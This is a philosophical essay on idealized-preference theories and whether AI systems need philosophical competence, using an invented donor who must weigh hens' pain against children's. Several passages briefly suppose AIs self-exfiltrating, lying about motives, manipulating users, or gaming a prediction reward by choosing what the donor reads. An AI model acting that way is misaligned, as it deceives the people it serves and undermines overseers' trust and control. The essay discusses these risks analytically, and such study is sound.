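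Michael Smith starts from a puzzle about motivation. Judging an act right seems to be having a belief, and someone who makes the judgement normally has some motive to act on it. But motives involve desires, and a belief about how the world is doesn't seem to guarantee any desire. Smith makes this less puzzling by analyzing the judgement as a belief about what one would favor under suitable conditions. He allows that tiredness or despair can stop the judgement from motivating someone, but he counts that as a failure of rationality. An error theorist could accept his analysis, since it is an account of what people mean by "right" and doesn't imply that anything is right.

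Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind full-information theories, and these intuitions explain why the adviser's verdict is supposed to bind the actual person. One is that a person's good must connect with what motivates her. The other is that the motives she would have with full information are better than the ones she has in ignorance. An idealized donor seems to satisfy both, because she starts from the donor's own psychology and loses only the donor's ignorance. Sobel gives the example of butter pecan ice cream: if you would like it once you tried it, it suits you even though you don't want it now, and saying so doesn't impose a foreign standard on you.

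Many of these theories are about what is good for the person herself, but the donor's rule is about hens and children after her death. Sobel notes that similar theories of a person's reasons for action usually count all her informed concerns, including those for others. The donor's rule requires a theory of this second kind.

### Why an anti-realist would idealize

A realist can easily explain why an adviser should be well informed, since someone who knows more is more likely to detect the truth about how much hens count. An anti-realist can't give this explanation, and Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that most anti-realists who idealize have no alternative to it. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a watch with a weak battery can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery would be no defect. Similarly, if attitudes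 determine which weight is right for the donor, it is unclear why the attitudes of an imaginary, better-informed donor should count instead of her own.

The obvious reason to idealize people's desires is that their actual desires give the wrong results. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Enoch grants that idealizing fixes such cases, but he thinks a theory needs more support than results that look right. Sobel interprets Enoch and several like-minded critics as accusing the theorist of rigging the procedure to match a prior idea of what is good.

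Lewis had suggested another answer, that idealizing only copies what people already do. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent value to detect. He makes an exception for theorists who say that ordinary thought about value is confused and offer an improved replacement. Sobel observes that this exception is large, since Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories as replacements of this kind.

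Sobel also has a more direct reply, based on a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever comes first. They can do this with no idea which flavor ought to win, because the facts they are trying to get right are about what each flavor is like to eat. A subjectivist can likewise inform the donor so that she knows what her options are like. If she wants something only because she pictures it wrongly, in a sense she doesn't want that thing as it really is. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

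Sobel's reply gives the AI a good reason to show the donor a battery farm. If she says "a thousandth" while picturing a sunny barnyard, her number isn't about the hens her foundation will deal with. But the reply justifies only making her picture more accurate. Firth's observer is also dispassionate and consistent, and an accurate picture of the farm doesn't settle whether the donor should set the weight while calm or while horrified. She probably can't have a fully accurate picture anyway, since she can't sample a hen's pain as she might sample an ice cream.

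### Whether one adviser could know enough

Sobel had earlier criticized full-information theories himself. In 1994 he argued that nobody could accurately forecast every life she might lead. For example, an adviser trying to compare all her possible first kisses could not, after the first few, experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody. The most plausible remedy he found was for the adviser to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

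The post by crazy88 and a co-author describes his objections to this. Remembering a life from a transformed outlook may be very unlike living it, so the adviser could misjudge even lives she has led. The process might also drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the donor would stay sane. Even without the amnesia, the donor changes over time, and her idealized selves at forty and seventy may disagree. Finally, an adviser used to near-perfection might see the donor's life as most of us would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the donor would be better off dead.

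Rosati's objection, as Norlin (1995) explains it in a review, is that an adviser who could fully appreciate different kinds of life would be so changeable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer one. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them, and she needs the right ones to appreciate either life. The donor's question raises a milder form of this difficulty. A person would learn to notice different things from twenty years of nursing sick children than from twenty years of running a sanctuary for hens, and it is hard to say what weight would seem right to someone completely shaped by both.

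Rosati also doubts that a person needs to care what her adviser wants. The adviser must have empathy to understand how much the person's blunt remarks hurt her friends. If the person herself has none, she may not care about the adviser's wishes, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate would want it. Murphy (1999) compares this to an objection some critics raised against John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from an agreement between imaginary people. They asked why such an agreement should bind real people. Murphy treats such worries as difficulties for the theory but does not claim they are decisive.

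Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. A theory could instead appeal to what the donor would want if she knew everything she can know, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. Rosati also complains that full-information theories cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers by counting personal ideals among those motives. If the donor feels nothing for hens but wishes she did, her adviser should consider both her indifference and her wish.

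An AI could avoid this problem in another way. The post by crazy88 and a co-author is mainly about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Ideal-adviser theorists want to define a person's good, so one absurd case can refute their theory. An AI only has to find out what is good for her, and a roughly right answer can be enough. It might simulate several versions of the donor, developed from different starting times along different paths, and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, an idea inspired by Nick Bostrom. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia. The post concedes that members would still be ignorant of lives they had not led, and that the parliament might also decide that the donor was better off dead.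 It also concedes that if most of her possible lives ended in madness, choosing members at random might produce a mad majority.

In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky says that a designer needs a theory of this kind to be specified in terms that a computer can check. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, however wisely one describes them, until one defines winning in such terms. Some kinds of idealization can meet this standard. If a man reaches for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water, an AI with a model of how he makes decisions can substitute its own beliefs for his and see what he would choose. Yudkowsky says that getting coherent advice from a realistic model of a messy human being is much harder. The donor needs that harder kind of help, because her commitments would still conflict after her beliefs about hens were corrected.

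The distinction between defining and finding out also raises Enoch's question again. A watch can be slightly wrong because there is a time for it to approximate. If the parliament's verdict isn't what makes a weight right for the donor, a subjectivist has to say what does. The co-authors' practical goal is modest, a future that is a "Nice Place to Live". A procedure could achieve that without a precise target if all the plausible targets were close together, but they may not be.

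### Too many ways to idealize

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after a suitable process of idealization. He says this had been something like his own best guess. His main difficulty is deciding which process is suitable. People are a jumble of desires, habits and intuitions, and idealization is supposed to turn the jumble into values. Requiring the process to leave a person's values unchanged therefore doesn't help, because she has no settled values to compare with the result until the process finishes. That test would work if people had a list of final goals written somewhere in their brains, since one could keep the list fixed, add information, and check that the improved person still had the same goals.

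Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Suppose the donor, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would convert her too. An idealized version of her that had read everything would have read the novel and become an egoist. She would now call that change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would call it an insight. The anti-realist cannot appeal to the true values to decide which description is right.

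Perhaps some process is best regardless of what the person thinks of it. Carlsmith finds full information the most promising candidate, since someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But a being with full information would hardly be human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light and can say only that they are a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz. This being insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Full information also wouldn't resolve every conflict among a person's values. If the donor can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she already has, more facts may not help.

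The donor's present attitudes may not settle which process of reflection to use, though relying on them might seem more in the spirit of subjectivism. She may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about hens. She can't resolve that by reflecting in the best way, because she is unsure which way is best. Her views about reflection also seem open to criticism. If her favorite method implied that she should stop caring about her grandchildren, she might reasonably reject the method.

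Defining the right process as the one she would choose if she were idealized is circular. It also rules out very little, because people who have been through a process tend to approve of it. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she might be grateful. Adding safeguards doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith considers letting ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while another ten check every step, but then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or someone to check the checkers.

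Carlsmith suggests several replies. The different processes might all lead to roughly the same conclusions. If they don't, their conclusions may still overlap a good deal. He thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so these would be mistakes for him even if his idealized selves agreed on little else. Vagueness is also common and often harmless. For example, there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly who counts as bald.

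He favors no longer treating any idealized self as an authority. The donor can consult as many hypothetical selves as she likes, but what they would think is just another fact about her, and she still has to decide how far to defer to them. In some of her decisions, she will be creating her values rather than discovering them. If that is right, the AI cannot finish reflecting for her and present the result as hers, which is a reason to ask her. The AI can still work out what her possible selves would say and where they would disagree, so that she knows what she is choosing between.

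### Two arguments in two orders

In an invented example, the donor starts by giving a hen's pain 0.2 of the weight she gives the same pain in a child. She then hears two arguments. Argument X moves the current weight halfway to 1, and argument Y halves it. If she hears X first, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and Y then lowers it to 0.3. If she hears Y first, the weight falls to 0.1, and X then raises it to 0.55.

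The difference matters to her grants. Suppose the foundation can spare either four hens or two children the same amount of pain each. At a weight of 0.3, the four hens count as much as 1.2 children, so the trustees should help the children. At 0.55, they count as much as 2.2 children, so the trustees should help the hens.

X turns a weight *w* into (*w* + 1)/2, and Y turns it into *w*/2. Hearing X and then Y gives *w*/4 + 1/4, while hearing Y and then X gives *w*/4 + 1/2. The order therefore changes the result by a quarter, whatever weight she starts with. Two donors who heard the arguments in the same order would also end a quarter apart if one started out thinking that hens count for nothing (*w* = 0) and the other that they count as much as children (*w* = 1).

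One might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a procedure that doesn't favor either argument, but there are several:

| Procedure | Donor's final weight |
|---|---|
| Hear X, then Y | 0.3 |
| Hear Y, then X | 0.55 |
| Try both orders and average the results | 0.425 |
| Work out how far each argument would move her from 0.2, and add the two changes | 0.5 |
| Keep hearing X and Y in turn | Approaches 1/3 just after each Y and 2/3 just after each X |

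The last row counts against the view that more time always helps. The longer she alternates between the arguments, the less her starting point matters, until her weight depends only on which argument she heard last.

If all of these count as reflection, "the donor's choice on reflection" doesn't refer to a single number. It can still rule some numbers out. Every procedure in the table ends above 0.2 and well below 1, so the donor would reject both her original weight and full equality. This is the limited agreement that Carlsmith hopes for. To get a single number, she or someone else has to choose a procedure.

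But the disagreement may be only apparent, and it takes some skill to tell. Suppose the donor began by assuming that hens feel pain. X is about how much their pain matters if they feel it, and Y is that there is only an even chance that they do. X should then raise the weight of a felt pain from 0.2 to 0.6, and Y should halve the result to allow for the chance that there is no pain. The answer is 0.3 in either order. The donor reached 0.55 because she wrongly applied X to a number that Y had already halved. An adviser who noticed this mistake would have removed the path dependence.

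Suppose instead that Y is an appeal to special loyalty to one's own species, which halves whatever weight the donor holds when she hears it. There may then be no mistake to find. Dai describes this divergence in his fifth possibility. It may seem to make philosophical competence unnecessary, because if neither end point is better, the AI could toss a coin to decide which argument to present first.

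That would be reasonable if the donor didn't care which answer the AI adopts, but she still does, and she might be appalled to learn that a coin flip had decided whether her money went to hens or to children. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's 2021 essay similarly argues that someone with firm convictions has something to lose by staking everything on convergence. The comment responds to people who think they would gain if reflection converges and lose nothing if it doesn't, because no outcome would then be better than any other. A donor who is certain that hens matter might sensibly prefer a cautious procedure that fills in the details without changing that conviction.

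When different ways of reflecting lead to different conclusions, the choice of procedure matters more to a donor who cares about the result, because her values alone don't determine it. A philosophically competent AI can show her where each procedure leads and whether they diverge because of a mistake, but if neither contains a mistake, it can't show her that one is correct. Someone who could predict both results could also steer her to either one just by choosing what to mention first.

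### Extending concepts to new cases

The arguments so far have been about hens, which the donor has at least thought about, but her rule also has to cover cases she hasn't considered. Suppose that after her death farmers begin to raise insects by the billion, and the trustees must decide whether insects count as "animals" that can "suffer" in the sense she intended.

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes his essays in a personal capacity, thinks that much of philosophy consists of answering questions like this. He compares it to out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning, which is how a system behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, philosophers might propose that knowledge is justified true belief and then test the proposal on strange cases. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief, but most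 people would deny that he knows the time. The familiar uses of a concept are like training data, and the strange case is like a new input. Philosophers seeking reflective equilibrium sometimes revise a familiar practice, as when someone who has always eaten meat decides that eating it is wrong.

AIs will often have to extend concepts in this way, because a world transformed by AI will be full of unfamiliar situations. For example, a designer may want an AI to be honest in circumstances that no honest person has ever faced. Carlsmith claims that in many such cases there may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept, but people still care how the AI extends it. He adds that people don't understand their own preferences about this very well, and that these preferences are probably complicated and contingent, meaning that creatures with a different psychology or history would have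 had different ones.

His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree, but so may people who start from the same values and refine the same concepts differently. Two trustees might both accept the donor's view that suffering matters because of how it feels. One might extend "suffering" to anything that struggles to escape injury, and the other only to animals whose behavior shows that pain preoccupies them. They would then give different answers about insects. Carlsmith says people may be attached to one way of extending their concepts because it is theirs, even though they could not describe it.

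This is why he calls what he wants from AIs "human-like" philosophy rather than simply good or correct philosophy. He leaves open whether some ways of doing philosophy are objectively right. But he expects the lessons of moral anti-realism to extend to some other philosophical questions, such as whether a concept still applies after science changes our picture of the world. The answer may depend partly on whether we are disposed to keep using the concept or drop it.

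It also explains why he thinks teaching an AI philosophy may be less like teaching it mathematics. One might expect all rational beings to arrive at similar mathematical practices, so an AI that became good at reasoning might pick up the right ones without special help. But if the way people extend ethical concepts is specific to humans, general intelligence alone would not lead an AI to adopt it. The AI would have to be brought up in it, as a child is in a culture. Its work would also be hard to check. A forecaster can eventually compare her predictions with events, but no event will show that the trustees were wrong about the moral weight of insects. Philosophers may come to agree, but they could still be mistaken.

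For training, Carlsmith recommends collecting high-quality examples of people extending a concept to a new case in real life, rather than relying mainly on the broad theoretical arguments in academic papers. He also suggests letting AIs reflect on their own ethical views in a safely contained setting and observing what views they reach. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do human-like philosophy, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

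The contrast with mathematics may be too strong. Carlsmith notes that much of philosophy may be an extension of clear thinking, plus logic, attention to the evidence and habits that work elsewhere, such as a preference for simple theories. An AI could learn all of these in subjects where its answers can be checked. But his 2021 essay gives a reason to doubt that they carry over. As with the statistician's curve, simplicity may be no guide where there is no truth to find. A preference for simple values would then be one more contingent thing the AI has to learn.

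Carlsmith defines human-like philosophy as the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, which creates a harder problem. Reflection is itself partly philosophical, so the difficulty from his earlier essay returns, because people who reflected in different ways might endorse different ways of reflecting. If the donor has no settled method for extending "suffering" to insects, the AI cannot learn one by studying her more closely. Carlsmith's best defense is that the match need not be exact. Two people with slightly different concepts of honesty, and slightly different ways of refining them, can both be honest in the situations that matter. He concedes that this is less reassuring in borderline cases, where small differences in the concept or the method can change the answer, and insects are a borderline case of suffering.

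Carlsmith accepts that different people may endorse different methods even after reflection. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with the question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and says only that the answer to each should be a human or a group of humans. So an AI that had mastered both the donor's method and her brother's could tell the trustees what the donor and her brother would each have concluded about insects, but the trustees would still have to choose whose method to use.

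## The case that asking people is enough

The obvious suggestion is to let the trustees choose a method themselves. People who favor asking can accept that ethics takes thought and argue that obedient AI, careful users and ordinary chances to correct mistakes will supply enough of it, so nobody has to make philosophical competence a separate goal.

### An order that covers what its giver forgot

The 2023 forum post on intent alignment gives a bold version of this view. Its author pictures an AI as a box with one input and one output. A user types a single command in ordinary language, and from then on the AI tries to carry it out as the user intended, however intelligent the AI becomes. Allowing only one command doesn't restrict the user, because the command could be to obey certain people from now on.

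Suppose the head of an AI company types "maximize ethical goodness" without having a worked-out theory of ethics. On this argument, his intention already deals with the problems that might follow, such as forgotten caveats, a partial wish to favor his friends, or power corrupting him until "goodness" means whatever pleases him. If someone had asked him just after he typed the command, he would have agreed that ethical goodness might include things he hadn't thought of. He would have denied that it included special terms for his friends, or that its meaning would change if he became corrupt. Anything clearly wrong that the AI might do would also look clearly wrong to him, so it would not count as following the command.

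The author also doubts that a superintelligent AI would misunderstand him. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 could probably have described a world that most people would prefer to this one, without cancer or poverty, even if it got some details wrong. A far more intelligent system actively trying to improve its philosophy would be very unlikely to do worse.

On this account, the only remaining worry is that the user's ethics may differ from other people's when he gives the command. He might be malicious, or he might have slightly different ideas about how to combine people's wishes. Weaker AIs might also have distorted everyone's judgment by then. The author's deliberately silly example is an advertising campaign so persuasive that whoever controls the first superintelligence sincerely orders it to fill the universe with Coca-Cola.

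The donor could give a similar order: "Use the weight I would stand behind, allowing for anything I have missed." That is better than giving a number because it protects her from a hasty first answer. But she has agreed to the caveats in advance without saying what they are, so the AI still needs philosophical skill to work out what she has missed and how much it would change her answer.

The appeal to clear wrongs doesn't help much with hens, either. If the AI proposed counting a hen's pain ten times as much as a child's, the donor would see that it had misunderstood her. But she wouldn't find it clearly wrong to count the hen's pain a tenth as much, or a hundredth as much, and the choice between those two weights could redirect most of her money.

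Timing is also a problem. The AI is tied to what the user means when she gives the command. This protects the donor if the poultry salesman calls the day after, but if he called the day before, the AI will preserve his influence on her. The Coca-Cola order raises the same problem with larger stakes.

The commenter under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who wanted people to work out which ways of doing philosophy they endorse before delegating it has a related complaint about the term "intent alignment". People can define it broadly enough to include that work, but the commenter doesn't think mainstream intent alignment research addresses it, and suspects that people will use the broad definition to justify research that fits only a narrow one.

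At most, then, the 2023 argument removes the need to solve ethics before building powerful AI.

### Careful overseers

Rohin Shah favored corrigible AI, which leaves more of the work to people. He posted a draft opinion for his newsletter in the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. In it, he hoped that this route would "just work", with researchers solving alignment and enough of the people overseeing AIs caring about philosophical questions to get them answered. He thought this was a question about humans rather than about AI.

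Dai answered that it was at least as much about AI, because AIs might corrupt the values of the people they serve, either by accident or because someone used them for that purpose. He had not seen a plausible solution to either problem that didn't require solving hard philosophical problems.

Shah was unsure about deliberate corruption but thought it looked like an incentive problem that policy might address. He was more confident about accidental corruption. Overseers who care about philosophy will worry about their values drifting, as many researchers already do. If they make this clear to a corrigible AI, and are risk-averse enough, the AI will take care not to corrupt them.

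Dai then asked who the overseers would be. Companies compete for customers, so AIs will probably obey their end users, and those users would also have to be careful. If AIs obey the companies instead, the people in charge gain tremendous power, which could itself corrupt them. Someone can also want to avoid risks without knowing how. In a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI may have to ask about many things, and the questions themselves might corrupt whoever answers them.

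This last objection is the most awkward for anyone who relies on asking. Suppose the AI wants to know how the donor thinks about hens, and asks whether it would matter to her if each hen had a name. She had never thought of hens as individuals, and now she can't help doing so. The AI meant to find out her view but changed it, and she can't easily say whether she has understood something new or her view just happened to shift because of the question.

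Shah agreed that the overseers' power was a problem. He replied to the other points that people could use the AI to deal with the risks. It could help them work out how to be cautious and build a theory of value corruption, and hold back any question that might be corrupting until the theory was complete. He added that these problems seemed independent of AI, since a corrupting question would presumably also corrupt a person who thought of it unaided.

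Dai preferred two technical approaches. One was to understand philosophical reasoning well enough that an AI could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other was a hybrid design that relies on idealized humans as well as actual ones. Either might let a powerful AI undo a user's corruption, because the AI would have a standard other than what the user now said. Shah asked why an overseer and a corrigible AI couldn't pursue those approaches together, since the AI's help should only make them easier.

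Dai replied that understanding philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't help much, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. And if people switch to the hybrid design later, any corruption from before the switch will probably remain.

Shah thought this could mean two things. One is that the problem is too hard for AI to help with, but that would be true whether or not people worked on it now, so it gives them no reason to start. The other is that AI won't be able to help *because* people neglected the problem, and he saw no argument for that.

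Shah and Dai disagreed about whether AI would be worse at philosophy than at technology. Shah expected AIs to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because developers seemed likely to produce them in a similar way. He also thought that humans are only barely capable of philosophical progress, which may leave AIs more room to improve, and that there is plenty of philosophical writing to train them on. Dai pointed out that there is far more scientific writing, and that scientists can check their ideas against experiments. He added that companies might put more money into technical ability because customers want it more. He also asked how anyone would know whether AIs were helping with philosophy, even if they appeared to be.

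Shah remained optimistic, but he admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and had removed it from the newsletter for that reason. He did offer one argument, that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has unsettled it. But he immediately added that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted along the way, we would not see it as corruption.

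Shah's argument about timing seems stronger. Dai gives reasons to start early, but he doesn't show that people have to finish before they have a corrigible AI to help them. Shah's proposal still involves a good deal of philosophy. An anti-realist can't define corruption as movement away from the correct values, so they have to specify which changes people would disown, and by which of their changing standards. Until they have a theory of corruption, the AI also needs some idea of which questions to hold back. It can hold back any it is unsure about and begin with those that seem harmless. But to find out whether the donor thinks naming the hens is a fair way to influence her, someone will probably have to describe the hens to her with names, which could itself influence her.

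So careful overseers may remove the need to solve the problem in advance, and they reduce what the AI has to do alone. But someone in the process still has to be competent, because the plan depends on overseers understanding the danger well enough to be careful.

### When a mistake is small or reversible

Carlsmith thinks AIs need to do philosophy in ways people would endorse, but he thinks some writers on alignment exaggerate how much depends on it. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that it is undesirable for an AI to kill people, copy itself out of its developers' control or lie about its motives. He considers such behavior the gravest danger because it could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Most of the other philosophical questions that AIs face have lower stakes, and a well-behaved AI that is unsure about one of them may be able to ask people.

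Yudkowsky argued that asking wouldn't be enough. If engineers tried to build a machine that maximized paperclips, it would make strange borderline objects that they wouldn't call paperclips. Telling it to check with people wouldn't help, because it would find borderline cases of "ask" and "say yes" too. Carlsmith answers that a concept only has to withstand as much pressure as a particular AI will put on it. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on its conduct, rather than a goal to maximize, is less likely to end up in the strange cases. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* similarly thinks that aiming for a world that is good enough, instead of maximizing the good, would avoid most of the risk of futures filled with suffering.

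Carlsmith also argues that borderline cases often matter less. Suppose someone who values life comes across a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation. There may be no answer to whether the pattern is alive. Even if it counts as alive, the features that make it a borderline case probably also mean it has less of what she values in ordinary living things.

Many mistakes are also survivable. People are probably getting philosophical questions wrong all the time, some trivial and some as serious as whether a fetus is a person. These mistakes can do great harm, but Carlsmith thinks they threaten the whole future only if they set people permanently on the wrong path. A good future may well require the right answers about consciousness and much else, but people don't need those answers now, or even a procedure that they know will produce them. They need to take the next few steps well, as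 they have always had to. Developers can therefore start by building AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use those AIs to work on harder questions.

The donor has asked for a permanent rule, so nobody will be able to correct her mistake. But the AI could suggest that she let the trustees revise the weight every ten years. She would give up very little, and her first answer would matter much less. Her answer could still do harm, because the trustees would revise it by their own standards, and no revision would help the hens that had suffered in the meantime.

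The argument about borderline cases is weaker when there are very many of them. Suppose a trustee can't decide whether an insect's pain counts for nothing or for a millionth as much as the same pain in a child. This hardly matters for one insect, but for ten billion, the second answer would make their pain count as much as the same pain in ten thousand children.

Carlsmith himself makes exceptions, and the most important is manipulation. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that an AI often couldn't find out by asking people what counts as manipulation. The situation might be too complicated for a person to understand, or there might not be time to ask. The AI might also foresee that the answer would depend on how it explained the situation. For example, the donor might agree to watch a film of a battery farm if the AI calls it "footage", but refuse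 if the AI calls it "an appeal to your feelings". People can't leave this problem for later AIs to solve, because the AIs that help with the research will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

His other exceptions include early decisions about settling space or governing the world, which may be hard to reverse. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai raises a broader worry about leaving hard questions for later. AIs might overtake people in most areas while remaining bad at philosophy, and by then it would probably be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way out, if the AIs themselves realize they are bad at philosophy and that this is a reason to stop. But he expects them to lack that judgment too, unless someone makes an effort to give it to them.

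Carlsmith's limits are a strong reason to think we don't have to solve philosophy first. They also narrow the claim that an AI must be competent, so that it covers only the philosophical questions where a mistake would be large and hard to undo, rather than every one the AI might meet. The donor's rule about insects could easily involve one of these questions.

### Competence that arrives by itself

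Capable AIs may develop philosophical competence without anyone needing to work on it, but they may not act on it. Carlsmith distinguishes this capability from the disposition to use it. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including working out how people would extend their concepts to a new case. But it could predict exactly which weight the donor would settle on and then write down a different one. Carlsmith regards this as another version of the familiar problem of getting an AI to use abilities it already has.

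The part about capability is true almost by definition, so it's little help in predicting when AIs will become good at philosophy, or whether a system that is superhuman at programming will be good at it. Carlsmith acknowledges that timing matters, since people will want competent help from systems well short of superintelligence.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog observes that humans evolved intelligence because it helped them reproduce, not because it helped them solve philosophical puzzles, yet they turned out to be able to do philosophy. He argues that AIs should eventually do better, because developers will aim more directly at clear thinking. He gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models above most undergraduates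 but below doctoral students.

He is not sure that general intelligence is enough. Careful reflection might only make an AI's beliefs more coherent, so an AI that began from the wrong starting points would stay wrong. An anti-realist would worry instead that the starting points may be somebody else's. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs trained on human writing to pick up many human intuitions, which would help, but humans disagree about some moral questions, including those about hens.

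He also describes two ways of improving on the default. In one, philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, ignoring whether they agree with the conclusions. The best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce, and a reader commenting on Forethought's site sees no obvious reason to believe they can. In the other, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, find out which ways work best in subjects where people can check the answers, and trust the AIs that reason in those ways on subjects where people can't. Another reader replies that the right way to reason may differ between the two kinds of subject, and that someone should use careful argument to adjust for the differences.

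Both proposals look for signs that different AIs are converging on the truth, so neither was designed for anti-realists. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant may be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. If so, the grading might give the donor two excellent advisers who disagree, and she would still have to choose between them.

According to Forethought's summary of an interview with him, he leans toward telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two instructions to eventually lead to the same result. An anti-realist has no reason to expect the results to match.

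If AI becomes philosophically competent by default, it may still need that competence, because a need can exist even when it is easily met. But the further claim that people must do the philosophy themselves first would then fail.

### Whether attitudes are easier to check

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that anti-realism might even make the AI's task easier. He argues that if humans can know things that nobody can verify, AIs probably can too. Someone might object that people have insight into morality only because moral truths depend on their own attitudes. He replies that such truths would be easier for an AI to find, because "what we'd care about in certain counterfactual settings is verifiable".

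Asking people is enough to some extent. Suppose the AI predicts that the donor will raise her weight to a twentieth after visiting a battery farm. Someone can take her to one, wait a month and ask her. With a thousand donors, developers could train an AI on many such predictions and find out how often it was right. A realist has no comparable test, because no observation would show that a twentieth was the true weight. Being able to test predictions this way also weakens Dai's point that philosophy has no counterpart to a scientist's experiments, at least where the question is what a person would think after some ordinary experience.

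The check is less useful for counterfactuals that nobody can bring about. Once the donor has heard argument X and then argument Y, nobody can find out what she would have said if she had heard Y first. Developers could try each order on a different group of similar donors, but they would learn only the average response, and hers may differ. Nor can anyone observe what she would believe after a thousand years of reflection. An AI might simulate her, but someone would have to check that the simulation thinks as she would over a period for which there is no evidence.

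A correct prediction also doesn't show which setting matters. An AI could verify where the donor ends up after each order of X and Y and still not know which number to write. Bentham's Bulldog's claim is about "certain" settings, and the original difficulty with idealization was how to choose them.

An AI could also make its own predictions come true. Suppose developers reward an AI for predicting what the donor will say after reflection, and also let it choose what she reads while she reflects. It could score perfectly by predicting "a thousandth" and giving her brochures from the poultry industry that persuade her to say so. Using one AI to predict and another to advise would help, and would require no philosophy. But someone would still have to decide what the second AI may show her.

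Bentham's Bulldog notes that nobody can verify the theory that moral facts are facts about idealized attitudes. If developers treat a test of what people would care about as a test of what is right, they rely on a philosophical claim that the test can't support. So anti-realism probably makes part of the work easier, but the AI or someone else still has to do the part that calls for philosophical competence.

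### Deciding how to ask

Before asking people what they want, someone has to decide whom to ask and how to word the questions. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum examines plans for AIs to follow the combined ethical views of society, including coherent extrapolated volition. He says the designers of such an AI have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

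Baum says designers can't leave these decisions to the AI or to the people it consults, because the way they set up the process determines how it will handle such questions. He gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them, which means someone had already decided who would vote on the question.

He thinks that some designers favor consulting society because they would rather not deal with ethics themselves. But designers have to make ethical choices even to hand the problem to others. If a self-driving car learns how to drive from its passengers, for example, nobody outside the car has a say about its pollution. An AI that consults only adults leaves out children, and people under fifteen make up about a quarter of humanity. It also leaves out future generations unless someone decides to include them. In the donor's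 case, nobody can consult the hens, which have the most at stake.

Next, someone has to decide how to measure the donor's view, including whether to ask her before or after she visits a farm. If there are several people to ask, someone also has to combine their answers. Suppose the donor gives up and lets three trustees set the weight, and their answers are a thousandth, a tenth and one. The foundation has to choose between relieving the same amount of pain in each of ten hens and in each of two children.

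| Rule for combining the three answers | Weight for a hen | What ten hens count as |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.367 | 3.67 children |
| Median | 0.1 | 1 child |
| Geometric mean (multiply the three, then take the cube root) | 0.046 | 0.46 of a child |

The money goes to the hens under the mean and to the children under either of the other rules. If the trustees vote on which rule to use, and each backs the one that comes closest to her own answer, each rule gets one vote. If they compare the rules two at a time instead, the median beats each of the others two votes to one. So a vote can settle the matter only after someone has chosen a voting method.

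Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views moves moral choices elsewhere rather than avoiding them, and often makes them harder to see. They imagine an AI deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Suppose that removing it scores three moral points and leaving it up scores four. A rule that permits any option with a positive score would let the AI do either, though leaving the photograph up would be preferable. A rule that puts preserving history first would require the AI to leave it up. So even when the scores are agreed, someone must still choose the rule for using them.

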